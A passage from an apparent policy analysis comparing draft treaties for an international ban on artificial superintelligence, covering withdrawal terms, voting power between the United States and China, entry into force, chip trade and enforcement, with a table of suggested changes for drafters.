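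This is more equal among the signatories, but it makes delay a useful tactic. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and let the agreement lapse. The same refusal would keep the limits in place under the Scher draft. The leading developers would gain most from a lapse because they have the data centres to resume training immediately. Finke also suggests that, if full agreement seems too unlikely, the consent of a chosen group of signatories could be enough, which would again give some states a privileged position.

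The two plans also differ on withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to catch up and started to build a data centre, signatories could leave in time to stay ahead. Roughly a quarter of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had a shorter notice period. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would prefer to have no withdrawal clause.

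Under the AI draft, a state must give 12 months' notice to withdraw, and it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before it leaves. It can still face Protective Actions afterwards. The CWC requires only 90 days' notice and lets a departing state keep its chemical industry.

The strict rule is safer, since under a short notice period one government's departure could set off a race within months. But it would bind small states more than large ones. The other parties could force a country with one data centre to give it up, while the United States would be unlikely to surrender three-quarters of the world's AI computing power on leaving a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger guarantees that the two powers could accept in advance, such as switches that would let each permanently shut off the other's clusters.

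### What other governments want

Governments outside the two leading AI powers have been asking for a larger role in making the rules. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China, called for AI governance centred on the United Nations. A year later, 29 countries agreed to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, reviving a Chinese proposal. The founders include Russia, Brazil, and ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

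Neither step was a response to a proposed ban on ASI, and joining a Chinese initiative may have more to do with trade or relations with Beijing than with principle. Still, these governments would probably find it hard to accept a council of two. It would also be awkward for China, which has promoted an organisation open to many countries, to take one of only two seats in the body with real power.

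Some proposals would give even fewer countries an equal place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a plan by the researcher Haydn Belfield that includes an NPT-style agreement on chips and an American-led partnership of allies to develop the most advanced AI. India, which has refused to join the NPT for more than fifty years, would quickly see the same unequal design in this plan.

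### Which tiers a drafter could remove

The seven questions give the following results for the Scher draft.

| Question | Result | What a drafter could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same ban? | Yes | Nothing needed |
| 2. No grandfathering? | Yes for ASI, no for large models | Let owners keep only models that they share |
| 3. Same inspections? | Same threshold, but two states have special powers | Use only the treaty's own inspectors |
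| 4. Equal votes? | No | Elect a larger council and limit the vetoes |
| 5. Equal power over entry into force? | No, if the agreement starts with two named states | Require a number of ratifications, with individual conditions |
| 6. Equal trade? | Nearly for chips, no for chip-making equipment | Publish the criteria and let a refused buyer appeal |
| 7. Same enforcement? | No | Bar the states involved from voting |

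The changes to inspections and entry into force look the most achievable, because the United States and China would lose little protection. Both could still watch each other with their own satellites and spies, and neither would have to act first.

Voting rights will be harder to settle. A drafter could offer the two countries a veto over raising the training limits, where caution does the least harm, but not over inspections. If they refused, the drafter could accept a council of two for the first three years and require the review conference to elect a larger one. The treaty would have to state the date, because the current draft says only that the council "initially" has two members, and once it exists only those two members can enlarge it.

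Better voting rules would improve enforcement only up to a point. A larger council could find that the United States or China had broken the agreement, which the two-member council could not do without the offender's consent. Members could then impose sanctions, at a high cost to themselves. But no government is likely to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, so the most severe penalty in the draft would in practice apply only to states without nuclear weapons.
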